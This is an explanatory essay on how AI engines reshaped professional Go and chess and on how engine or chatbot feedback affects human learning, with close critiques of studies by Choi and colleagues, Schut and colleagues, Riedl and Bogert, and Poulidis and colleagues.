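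Players could think carefully about what they copy and still end up this uniform. If an engine shows that a popular joseki lowers one side's win rate by 3 points, every careful player has a reason to drop it, and all of them will drop it at about the same time. Opponents who have studied the same engine will also know how to punish it. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, a single deviation in the longest new sequences can badly damage a player's position, so anyone who plays these sequences has good reason to know them exactly.

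The quality of a pattern explains less of players' agreement when several patterns are nearly equal. If the engine gives one pattern a 50.0 per cent chance of winning and another 49.5, the gap is too small to be reliable, and players with different tastes should divide between the two. If almost everyone picks the first, they are deferring to a ranking that means very little. Choi and colleagues lean towards this explanation, writing that players put the engine's numbers ahead of their own characteristics and preferences, at least early in the game. Comparing each pattern's popularity with the size of its advantage over the next best would test this directly.

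The new patterns are also fairer than the old ones, in that the engine's win-rate estimate changes less from move to move. By that measure, professionals replaced worse patterns with better ones. But the measure also comes from an engine, so a bias it shares with the engines professionals learned from may make the new patterns look better than they are.

Some professionals copied openings before 2017 too. One reader of *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, an essay by a Go teacher, replied that players had always adopted an opening once some master began winning with it, mostly without understanding it. But there used to be many masters, with different styles, and now nearly everyone learns from engines that largely agree.

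### Why the strongest players changed most

The change was greatest among the best players. Choi and colleagues ranked professionals each year and compared the top tenth with the bottom tenth. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top group and 52.6 per cent of those played by the bottom group. The figures they give for 2003 are 4.02 and 2.48 per cent. These must be the shares of the ten patterns most common in 2021, since the four most common patterns in 2003 made up at least 8 per cent by themselves. The increase therefore reflects both the arrival of new patterns and a loss of variety.

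The gap between the groups is smaller than it looks, because one unusual move among the eight takes a corner out of the common patterns. If players stay on a common path 95 per cent of the time at each move, they complete all eight moves in 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent, of corners. At 92 per cent per move, the figure is 51 per cent. A difference of about 3 points per move would therefore produce nearly the whole gap. Whether a corner stays within the common patterns also depends on both players, and strong players meet other strong players more often.

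Choi and colleagues think the best players are better at working out why an engine's pattern is good and how to follow it up. The best players also have no stronger human to learn from. Mok Jin-seok, who coached the South Korean national team, gives the first point some support in Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo*, where he says Shin Jin-seo absorbs engine moves better than other professionals do.

Top players may simply remember more opening moves rather than understand them better. In the forum thread where towforce quoted from the magazine feature on Go, Uri Blass suggested that they can memorise more moves in the same training time. Eight moves from a known sequence look the same whether the player understands them or not. The difference would appear when an opponent leaves the sequence with a slightly inferior move, which a player can exploit only by knowing the reasons behind the sequence.

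This is compatible with the earlier results on move quality, in which weaker professionals gained more than stronger ones. Choi and colleagues' pattern shares measure how often players choose the same sequence, while win-rate loss measures how much a move reduces a player's chance of winning. Suppose a weaker player used to lose 5 points with a certain corner move and now loses 1, while a stronger player used to lose 2 and now plays the engine's top move. The weaker player has gained 4 points without adopting the common pattern, whereas the stronger one has adopted it but gained only 2.

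### More new moves, less variety

The loss of variety is compatible with the rise in the Novelty Index after 2016, which occurred because games departed earlier from all previous games on record. The first professional game with a new corner sequence differs from all earlier games. If 500 later games repeat that sequence, corner play becomes less varied, but each of those games may still be new as a whole because the other corners differ.

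Professionals disagree about whether their openings have become more varied. In Dong-Ilbo's *바둑 기보 대신, 엔비디아 칩 가득* (2026), Kim Ji-seok, who has won more than 1,000 professional games, says they have, because engines suggest a much wider range of moves. The same article reports that Hong Soon-man, who studies Go engines at Yonsei University, calculated how many new moves have appeared in games since the 1960s. His index, on a scale up to 1, rose from between 0.3 and 0.4 in 2015 to nearly 0.6 after AlphaGo. He thinks professionals became more adventurous when they saw an engine win with moves no human would have played. But the Chinese professional Ke Jie said in 2021 that seeing the same openings over and over was tiring and painful, according to Griffin.

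Kim Ji-seok may be describing how players at home can now consider moves that teachers once ruled out, while Ke Jie may be describing what spectators see professionals choose in tournaments. Choi and colleagues' data support Ke Jie's description of tournament play, but the data end in 2021, so openings could have become more varied since.

Relying on one program has a practical risk too. South Korean professionals train with KataGo, while China has its own engine. Hong Min-pyo, who manages the South Korean national team, told Dong-A Ilbo that training players would become difficult if anything went wrong with KataGo or its updates stopped. If KataGo misjudges a popular corner sequence, most South Korean professionals will probably learn the same mistake.

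### What the players say about copying

Some of the most critical testimony comes from Michelle Kim's feature for MIT Technology Review, *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think* (2026). She writes that players now try to copy the engine's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand them, instead of inventing their own. Lee Sedol's remark about the answer key comes from these interviews, which also appear in Griffin. There he says that he used to inspire fans by advancing the techniques of Go, and that he lost his reason for playing when engines arrived.

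Lee has sometimes been less pessimistic. In *8 years later*, a 2024 post on Google's blog, he wrote that players around the world had used AlphaGo to look for new moves and ideas. Kim Taek-geun (2026) reports in *신진서의 승전보 다시 읽기* that after Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo in July 2026, Lee said Shin was going beyond imitation and creating something of his own. Google owns AlphaGo and published the first statement, and the second followed a celebrated win, so both may be more positive than his usual opinion.

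Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest female professionals, says in Griffin that changing was hard and that she needed time to give up everything she had learned, because the intuition she had built up over the years "turned out to be wrong". She also says that learning from the engine depends less on reasoning through each move than on developing a gut feeling.

That could mean she is copying, but it also fits the skilled intuition that Kahneman and Klein describe. A player who has tested hundreds of corner positions with an engine may recognise a good move in a new position without being able to explain it. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, is less optimistic in the same article. She thinks the best players can reproduce engine moves, but that even they have not worked out the general principles behind them.

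Shin Jin-seo's match rate of 37.5 per cent, which Griffin traces to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, doesn't establish whether he copies engine moves. The best player in the world would probably match a strong engine more often than other professionals even if he had never used one. To show that he copies, the study would have to compare his rate with that of equally strong players who had trained without engines.

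Shin Jin-seo says in the feature that he has to follow the engine's directions "to some extent". According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’*, he said at an event for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match that he used to play just to win or lose, but now wants to play Go he can explain. In the same article, Ryu Dong-wan, who trains about 30 young people hoping to turn professional, warns that pupils who rely on engines before they develop their own style may end up able to solve only problems they already know.

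### Leaving the pattern

On a more favourable view, the engines' main lesson was to stop following a joseki when the rest of the board makes another move better. An engine evaluates each move by its effect on the whole board. If the next move of a joseki is worth less than a move in another corner, the engine recommends leaving the joseki unfinished. Players who learned this would be using the engine to judge when a joseki fits, which takes more than memorising it.

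Choi and colleagues' data provide little evidence about this skill. The researchers counted a pattern only if the players took turns in the corner for eight moves, which excludes cases where White plays elsewhere and Black moves again in the corner. They found usable patterns in 52,507 games, three quarters of the total, and in some of the remaining games a player may have left a corner early. They also concentrated on the first corner in which a fight broke out, because stones elsewhere affect the later ones. Their figures therefore describe the corner where the whole board matters least and a memorised sequence is most likely to fit.

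An official of the Korea Baduk Association said in Segye Ilbo's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부* that players often depart from engine sequences because they can't fully follow the engine's reading, and that fights in the centre of the board often begin at that point. This could still be selective use, if players leave a sequence just before it becomes too difficult and choose moves that a human can handle. But a player who has forgotten the next move also leaves the sequence, and the game record would look the same in both cases.

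Choi and colleagues' figures on thinking time show more clearly where professionals rely on preparation. After engines became public, players spent less time on standard patterns and more on later stages, where games diverge and preparation is of little use. This is sensible, but it needn't be deliberate. Players have limited time on the clock, so anyone who plays memorised corner moves quickly will have more left for the middle game.

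## AlphaZero's ideas in grandmaster chess

Go professionals got superhuman engines and unfamiliar ideas at the same time, so it is hard to tell which changed their play. Chess players had been training with superhuman engines since the 2000s, about ten years before they got unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and DeepMind never released it. Grandmasters already had engines that could check any move, so AlphaZero could help them mainly by showing that some neglected moves were worth checking.

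### What AlphaZero's games showed

DeepMind published only ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and another 200 a year later, according to *Computers and chess masters*. In January 2019, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan published *Game Changer*, a book with many more games and detailed analysis. Since 2018, players had also been able to run Leela Chess Zero, which uses the same methods.

AlphaZero often advanced the pawns at the edges of the board, which start in front of the rooks. Beginners learn to leave these pawns alone, because they shelter the king after castling and do little to control the centre. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, cite *Game Changer* for this habit and give the moves a4 and h4 as examples. (Players name a square by its column, a to h from White's left, and its row, counted from White's side.)

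AlphaZero also gave up material more readily than people do. A human who sacrifices a pawn usually expects to win it back or attack the king within a few moves. AlphaZero often accepted a lasting deficit for more space and more active pieces. Programmers had built human knowledge into older engines, including values for the pieces, and these engines treated a sacrifice as a loss if its benefits came beyond the end of their search.

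The economist Tyler Cowen lists a few more ideas in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022). A white pawn on h6, deep in Black's position, can be stronger than players had thought. Cowen adds that plenty of weak players had always liked pushing the h-pawn, though perhaps for the wrong reasons. The queen is occasionally well placed on the corner square a1, and openings from the early twentieth century, such as the Queen's Gambit, turned out to be very sound.

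### Carlsen's hero

Magnus Carlsen, world champion from 2013 and the highest-rated player in history, is the best-known student of AlphaZero's games. In June 2019 he called AlphaZero his hero and said, "I have become a very different player in terms of style". *Computers and chess masters* describes him as, from 2018, clearly favouring activity over material and often sacrificing for long-term advantages. Between July 2018 and October 2020 he played 125 classical games without a loss, winning 42 and drawing 83.

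The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied whether AlphaZero gave leading chess players new ideas. In their abstract, reproduced on Marginal Revolution, they claim the first causal evidence that such a program can do this, and conclude that at least the highest-rated player ever (Magnus Carlsen) learned and adopted its ideas. Cowen doubts that these ideas explain much of Carlsen's success in 2019. He points out that Carlsen has lost games since then, and his opponents haven't been beating him with surprising queen moves to the corner. He thinks that finding more talented players through the internet, or practising endgames with an ordinary engine, improved chess far more than AlphaZero did.

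The dates support some of this doubt. Carlsen's unbeaten run began when only ten AlphaZero games were public, although he could already have been studying with Leela Chess Zero. His measured move quality in 2018 and 2019 was among the best of his career but below his peak of 2012 and 2013, before AlphaZero existed. Carlsen's statement is good evidence that he studied AlphaZero's games and changed his style, but much weaker evidence that the new style made him stronger.

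### No jump in accuracy

If AlphaZero's ideas had improved elite chess as much as engines improved professional openings in Go, the change should be visible in the moves. *Computers and chess masters* looked for it in 11.6 million moves from classical games played between 1985 and 2021. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci selected the 20 highest-rated players of each year, the 20 best under the age of 20 and the 20 best over 65. They used the engine Stockfish 16 to judge moves 11 to 60 of each game. Their main measure was accuracy, a percentage that falls when a player's moves reduce the chance of winning.

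The top players' accuracy started to rise in the mid to late 1990s, levelled off in the early 2010s, and dipped in the late 2010s, when neural-network engines arrived. Juniors' accuracy jumped around 1999, as home computers and the internet spread, and the over-65s improved from the mid-2010s. A statistical search found no sudden changes in the top 20's accuracy.

The oldest group's late improvement is the opposite of the pattern in Go, where younger players gained most. But few people over 65 play at a high level, and some of the 20 did not play every year, so a few very strong players reaching that age could have raised the group's average without anyone improving.

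Bilalić and colleagues also report that the top players' accuracy rose along with the strength of the best available engine, with a correlation of 0.75. This is weak evidence of cause, because any two things that rise over the same 37 years will correlate. The absence of a jump in accuracy after 2017 is more informative. By their figures, the best engine on sale reached 2872, Carlsen's peak rating, in 2006. Elite chess players therefore had more than ten years before 2017 to correct mistakes they could find with a superhuman engine, whereas Go professionals started that year.

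Accuracy scores could also fail to reflect AlphaZero's influence. If Stockfish rates a quiet move and a sacrifice as equally good, a player who switches from one to the other, in a change of style like Carlsen's, gets the same score even if human opponents find the sacrifice harder to answer. Grandmasters also have reasons to choose moves that the engine rates slightly lower, which reduces their accuracy even when it improves their results.

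### Choosing a line the opponent hasn't studied

Leading players often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following sequences they have checked with an engine, according to TechSpot. Both sides know that accurate play leads to equality. TechSpot reports that draws have become more common among the best players, and gives the 2018 world championship match between Carlsen and Caruana as the extreme case. They drew all 12 classical games, and Carlsen kept his title in a faster play-off.

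This gives players a reason to pass over the engine's first choice. Suppose a grandmaster with White can choose between two openings. The engine gives line A an expected score of 0.54 and line B 0.47. The opponent has memorised A as far as a safe draw, so in practice it is worth 0.50. The opponent has never looked at B and must find the right replies during the game. For any line,

practical value = engine's score + (chance that the opponent errs × cost) − (chance that the player errs × cost).

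If an error loses a player 0.20, and the opponent errs in 30 per cent of games while the well-prepared player errs in 5 per cent, the value of B is 0.47 + 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.52. B is then the better choice, even though the engine correctly rates A as the better line. If the opponent has studied B and errs in only 5 per cent of games, B's value drops back to 0.47.

This kind of preparation depends on the engine. A player can use it to see how much B loses against perfect replies, how many replies are good enough, and whether the best one looks natural to a human. B loses most of its value once someone plays it in a tournament, because every future opponent can look up the best reply the same evening.

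Choosing openings that engines rate slightly lower works better in chess than in Go, partly because of the rules. In chess, a game in which one player has a small opening advantage usually ends in a draw, so a player loses little by giving that advantage up. Go has practically no draws, and a player who keeps a small advantage to the end wins. Go professionals therefore had less reason to look for alternatives to the corner sequences that engines rated highest.

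Schut and colleagues describe similar choices later in the game. Human players in a drawn position may complicate it, hoping their opponent will make a mistake, even if this slightly lowers their expected score against a perfect opponent. When they have the better position, they often simplify to reduce risk. AlphaZero learned by playing an opponent exactly as strong as itself and had no incentive to win quickly, so it sometimes chose slow plans that a tired human with little time left would be wise to avoid.

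AlphaZero's general ideas may be especially useful to players who choose moves for practical reasons. A memorised sequence helps only if the opponent follows it, but a player who understands when an early h4 is strong can try it in more openings than any opponent can prepare for.

### Looking for ideas inside the network

Sadler and Regan identified AlphaZero's habits by studying its games, so they could find only patterns that a person would notice. Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, searched the program's neural network instead. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues had already found many human chess concepts in the network, although its training included no human games.

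Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues mainly used a layer that produces 16,384 numbers. They represent a concept as a direction, *v*, which is a list of weights, one for each number in *z*. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, *v · z*, for how strongly the concept is present.

To find the weights, the researchers run AlphaZero's search from a position and record the line it chooses along with some it rejects. They assume that a concept explains the choice, for instance that the chosen line gives White more space. The concept's score should then be higher along the chosen line (+) than along a rejected one (−) after each move *t*. Of all the weights that satisfy this condition, they take those with the smallest total size:

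minimise |*v₁*| + |*v₂*| + |*v₃*| + … such that *v · z⁺ₜ* ≥ *v · z⁻ₜ* for every *t*.

This is a convex optimisation problem, a type in which a computer can reliably find the best solution because there are no second-best solutions for it to get stuck in. Minimising the total size sets most weights to zero and leaves a simple concept. (Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the condition, so a practical version has to require some minimum gap between the scores.)

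Suppose the list had only three numbers, for material, space and king safety. After the chosen line they are 3, 6 and 2, and after the rejected line they are 4, 2 and 2. Giving space a weight of 1 and ignoring the rest produces scores of 6 and 2, so space alone can explain the choice. Giving material a weight of 1 as well produces 9 and 6, which still puts the chosen line ahead but uses more weight than necessary. The numbers in the real network have no such labels, so the researchers find a set of weights without knowing which chess idea it represents.

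A single comparison could easily produce a meaningless direction, so Schut and colleagues compare the line AlphaZero chose with several rejected lines that branch off at different moves. If AlphaZero chose a line to prevent something, they reverse the inequality.

They also tested the method on concepts people had already labelled. On positions that the calculation had not used, the condition held 99 per cent of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92 per cent for themes from a collection of strategic puzzles, and only 76 per cent for the concepts built into Stockfish. When they shifted the network's numbers in the direction of a strategic theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles with that theme, which suggests that it uses these directions to choose moves.

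### Filtering out what is useless or already known

The researchers wanted to find advanced ideas, so they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. By the Elo formula, the stronger version would score about 0.61 points per game against the weaker one. Most of the directions they found were still useless because they described only one position or something players already knew.

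Schut and colleagues next tested whether another network could learn each concept. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's first choice in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student learned much more from the concept's positions. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

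The last filter was for novelty. The researchers passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. They used each set to build a collection of basic directions, and tried to reconstruct every concept from each collection:

novelty = reconstruction error using human games − reconstruction error using AlphaZero's games.

The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error regardless of how many basic directions they used. This novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the learning test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the learning test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

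The novelty test shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, which doesn't mean that no human knows it. Grandmasters might understand an idea well but rarely use it because it is risky or because opponents avoid the positions where it works, and the idea would still look new.

### A bishop that takes a detour

One position from the experiment illustrates these concepts. On White's ninth move, a grandmaster played the bishop to e3, which brings a piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero played it to g5 first. If Black drives it away by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop goes to e3. Both sides have then used one extra move, so the position is the same as after the grandmaster's move except that Black's pawn is on h6.

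In one continuation this pawn decides the game. Black castles, and White exchanges knights on d4, recapturing with the queen. Black then moves a knight to g4, which opens a bishop's line to the queen. White captures the knight with a pawn instead of saving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop on e3 recaptures.

White has given up the queen, worth about nine pawns, for a knight and a bishop, together worth about six. White has no immediate checkmate and keeps bringing out pieces. According to *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the version of the study published in 2025, White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

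After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called Bg5 clever because, with the pawn on h6, Black's plan of advancing another pawn to f5 works less well and White has a target for a pawn attack. The comment that Schut and colleagues quote doesn't mention the queen sacrifice, and AlphaZero's main line doesn't include it. A player could therefore find Bg5 by familiar reasoning, without discovering anything new about queens.

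The Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* makes a similar objection. Strong players often know an idea and see it in a position, but miss a critical move when they calculate the consequences. They may also find it harder to choose between several ideas than to think of them. The grandmasters could have missed AlphaZero's moves because they calculate less well than it does, not because they lacked the concept.

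Studying a dozen positions can't make a grandmaster much better at calculating, so if all the missed moves came from weak calculation, studying AlphaZero's solutions should have made little difference. But examples can teach a player which moves are worth calculating, and that would be useful even if every idea was old.

### Four grandmasters before and after

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. One was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the others between 2700 and 2800. The 2025 version describes all four as former or current world champions, which is true if women's and blitz titles count. Gukesh won the main title in December 2024, more than a year after Schut and colleagues first published their results.

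Each grandmaster first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's move in each position, with its main line and some alternatives. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles randomly between the first and final rounds, and never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* identifies the grandmasters by number in its results, so readers can't tell whose scores are whose.

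| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.)

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving nearly half. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The grandmaster who had missed Bg5 went from solving none of the four puzzles on that concept to solving two. One of the new solutions was a bishop move that forced a black rook onto a passive square before White started play on the other side of the board.

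The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, even the least scattered results give a standard error of about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. It is still unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

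### What the grandmasters may have learned

The study had no control group, so even a real gain could have more than one cause. After seeing a dozen solutions, any strong player would notice that the right answer is often a quiet or odd-looking move, and could look for such moves in the final test without having learned any specific concept. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with top players, who look for unusual ideas all the time.

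The grandmasters may have improved partly by learning how AlphaZero plays in general, as the student network did. When the network trained on one concept's positions, it also improved on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers could separate this general improvement from learning the concept itself because they had trained a comparison network on random positions. To do the same with people, they would have to show half of the grandmasters solutions to unrelated AlphaZero positions and compare the two groups' scores in the final test.

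With so few players and puzzles, differences in difficulty matter too. Each grandmaster worked on different concepts, so the table can't show who learned best. It also can't show whether players who start with lower scores learn more, because a player who was unlucky in the first test would tend to gain in the second without learning anything. But luck should even out across the group, so it doesn't explain why the average rose.

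Another problem is that the test counts only AlphaZero's move as correct. The score therefore measures how often players matched AlphaZero, and a grandmaster who finds an equally good move gets no credit. Schut and colleagues observed that in the final test players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. They call this overthinking and suggest that the players fell back on familiar strategies. But a player who rejects an engine-like move as too hard to handle may be making a sensible choice. The researchers could have distinguished overthinking from sensible choices by using a different engine to calculate how much each rejected move would have gained.

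In one unsuccessful case, the concept involved playing for space while behind in material. In the first test, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance and understood the general plan, though not its finer points. In the final test, AlphaZero's move was another pawn advance, a4. The grandmaster considered it but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook was badly placed after that reply, and White could keep pushing the pawn to weaken Black's position.

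A player with an engine could have put the rook on that square and tried different continuations until the reason became clear. The grandmasters had limited time and could only read the lines the researchers had chosen. The 2025 version of the study suggests that future experiments let participants play their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. Go professionals gained this kind of access when public engines arrived, and most of their measured improvement came after that.

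## Amateurs and pupils using the same chess engines

Anyone with an internet connection can now use a chess engine far stronger than the world champion, and its evaluations are as clear to a beginner as to a grandmaster. Research on amateurs suggests that whether this accurate feedback helps them improve depends on when they consult the engine and whether they have thought for themselves first.

### Which games amateurs ask about

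Lichess, a free chess website, lets players have Stockfish analyse any finished game. The analysis shows how much each move gained or lost and what the best move would have been. *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) used the site's records to find out who asks for this analysis and who learns from it.

Lichess shows whether a game has been analysed, but not who requested the analysis. The researchers therefore used only games between people and programs, where the person almost certainly requested it. They collected 403,010 games by 52,251 players, including none after a player's 50th, and used Stockfish to score all 70 million moves. The players had an average rating of about 1590 and an average accuracy of 88 per cent.

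Players had a 21 per cent chance of asking for analysis after a success and an 11 per cent chance after a loss. These estimates come from 8,304 players who analysed some of their games but not all, because data from players who always or never did so can't show what makes a person ask. Stronger players were more willing to look at their losses, with an extra 300 rating points raising the odds of analysing a loss by about 23 per cent.

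Players clearly prefer to analyse their wins, but the reason is unclear. Losing may wound their pride, or a tired or bored player may both lose more and care less about the analysis. When Riedl and Bogert adjust for such changes in motivation, they find that players are slightly more likely to analyse losses than wins. But this estimate changes sign between two versions of the model, and its standard error in the first version is about nine times its size.

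### Whether the analysis helped

The number of games a player had analysed was unrelated to the accuracy of their later games. When the researchers counted wins and losses separately, each analysed loss was associated with a gain of 0.05 accuracy points and each analysed win with a drop of 0.05. In their abstract, they present this as evidence that feedback on failures helps people and feedback on successes harms them.

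Chance could produce the same pattern. Suppose a player whose usual accuracy is 88 scores 82 in a game, loses, analyses it and then returns to 88. The analysis seems to have added 6 points. If the player scores 94, wins, analyses the game and returns to 88, the analysis seems to have cost 6 points. Such false effects should shrink when the data include more games per player, and the estimates do shrink:

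| Games included per player | Per analysed loss | Per analysed win |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| First 50 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| First 70 | +0.03 | −0.01 |

Real learning would also fade like this if the first few analysed games taught players the most.

Riedl and Bogert's revised analysis no longer supports the claim in the abstract. They looked for factors that change how often players ask for analysis without otherwise affecting how well they play, and chose two: whether a player had used the feature before, and how many games other people analysed that day, which falls when the site has technical problems. With this correction, analysing games has no effect on accuracy, whether the player won or lost. They conclude that motivated players would have learned just as much without the engine.

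That conclusion may go too far. Players may discover the analysis feature in the same week they start taking chess seriously, so the first of these measures is not independent of motivation. The correction also includes a term for unexpectedly losing the current game. If players lose less often after learning something, this term could absorb part of the effect of learning. The study is stronger evidence that access to analysis did little for the average amateur than that it can't help anyone.

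The gap between strong and weak players grew slightly. Each analysed game was associated with a gain of 0.037 accuracy points for the stronger half of players and 0.021 for the weaker half. After 50 analysed games, the difference adds up to 0.8 points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 6.5 points in accuracy between games. These figures also include the effect of motivation, so the stronger players may just have been working harder.

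Openings became less varied on Lichess, as corner sequences did in professional Go. Riedl and Bogert compared the variety of openings in the 15 days before and after each of 42 updates to the site. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after the 24 updates whose release notes mentioned analysis, and rose by 0.19 after the other 18. It did not change significantly around 100 randomly chosen dates. The fall is barely significant (p = 0.043), and updates that mention analysis may not lead people to use it more. Players who had analysed more games were also slightly more likely to repeat an opening from their last five games. Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that some of the variety may have been lost because players gave up bad openings.

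### One extra button

Players on Lichess chose whether to use the engine. Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* by randomly assigning pupils to different kinds of help. Their 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and trained at home for 12 weeks. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that all had trained for at least a year and about half were 18 or younger. Participants received 10 dollars for taking part and could earn bonuses of up to 150 dollars.

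Everyone played against an engine set to their own level and continued their usual lessons with a coach. According to the researchers' project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the program alerted both groups in critical positions that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After the pupil moved, the program confirmed the choice or showed and explained the missed move. One group could also press a button at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

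| | Automatic help only | Automatic help and button |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | alert in critical positions | same alert, plus the best move on request |
| After the move | feedback with explanation | same feedback |
| Improvement after 12 weeks | 64% | 30% |

Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that pupils with a button for requesting moves asked for about five per game in the first week and 11 by the twelfth. They did better during training games but worse when tested without help. The difference persisted in follow-up tests weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*.

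Some pupils knew that the button was bad for them. One told the researchers that using it "won't win me games against humans later on". When the researchers asked the group with the button which kind of training they would choose in future, the most common answer, given by 40 per cent, was no tips at all.

The two groups differed less in final performance than in how much they improved. If both had started at 100, the pupils with the button would have finished at 130 and the others at 164, which is 26 per cent higher. Pupils with the button also played 24 per cent fewer training games. If learning were proportional to the number of games, playing less would have reduced their gain from 64 per cent to about 49, which explains less than half of the drop to 30. The rest must come from learning less in each game.

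Poulidis and colleagues attribute the result to pupils controlling their own help, but only the pupils with the button could see the answer before moving. A button that only triggered an extra alert would have tested control by itself, and might have done little harm. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against letting pupils see the answer too early than against letting them decide when they need help.

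The experiment also does not show that engines harm pupils overall, since both groups improved more than club members who had not taken part. This comparison is weaker because those members were not randomly assigned to go without the training program, but it suggests that the program helped even the pupils with the button.

### Deciding before looking

Accurate feedback can correct a player's judgement only if the player has chosen a move before seeing the engine's. In the example from the start, a player who chooses move C and then checks the engine learns that C loses 13 points. If the engine shows move A first, the player plays A and never discovers that C would have been tempting.

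The way of using an adviser that gives the best result can therefore be a bad way to learn. In an earlier example, asking the adviser only when unsure raised a player's score from 60 to 94.5 but hid 35 of the player's 40 mistakes.

This fits Poulidis's finding that requests were most harmful in positions that were difficult but within the pupil's reach, and made little difference in very easy or very hard ones. The pupils chose where to ask, so this part of the evidence is not experimental, and those who asked in the difficult but reachable positions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

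There is less evidence that learners must also examine why their move differed from the engine's. Both groups of pupils received the same explanations after moving, and Riedl and Bogert say they couldn't measure how closely players studied their analysis. A player who only reads the score probably learns less than one who tries to refute the bad move, but neither study tested this. Learners also don't need to decide first on every move. By the end, the pupils with the button asked for one move in every three to four and chose the rest themselves, and they still improved.

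Deciding first also risks making people cling to their opinion. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked tournament players to evaluate positions from past games and let them revise their answers after advice from a stronger or weaker player. The advice did not narrow the gap between strong and weak players, partly because the weaker players lost more by sticking to their first evaluation. However, the advisers were people, whom a player has more reason to doubt than Stockfish.

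In Schut and colleagues' experiment, all four grandmasters tried the puzzles before seeing the solutions, so their improvement can't show whether the order mattered.

Nobody seems to have repeated the chess experiment yet, but studies of other subjects have found a similar gap between how well people perform with help and how much they learn. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested the chatbot GPT-4 in high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted access did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in an exam without it, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. A guided version raised practice scores by 127 per cent, but those students did only as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

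*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that students in a course on mathematical proofs who were randomly assigned early access to AI help scored higher on homework. They had no detectable advantage in the next exam, which they took without AI. Later, when everyone had access, students who sent the chatbot more messages got lower marks in the following exam, though this may be because struggling students asked more.

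*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which help was easier to get for some participants, who then asked for it more often. People who asked for help did worse once they no longer had it. The paper suggests encouraging a first attempt, delaying help, giving partial hints or prompting people to reflect. The results make these ideas plausible, but the experiment did not compare them with one another.

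### How far professionals meet this condition

Professionals have to choose their own moves in tournament games because engines are banned. In a Go game of more than 200 moves, each player makes over 100 decisions without help and can compare them all with an engine's choices afterwards. When Shin Jin-seo looks for the moves where his win rate fell, he is checking judgements he has already made. His morning habit of looking for the blue spot that marks the engine's preferred move is closer to asking for the answer, unless he guesses the move first. Learning corner sequences from the screen has the same weakness, because the player sees the moves before trying to find them.

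No rule stops professionals from consulting an engine too early at home, but they have a strong reason to resist because they earn their living by playing without help. Chess pupils who had already spent more hours a week on the game lost much less from having the button, though they still lost something, and being a stronger player did not reduce the loss.

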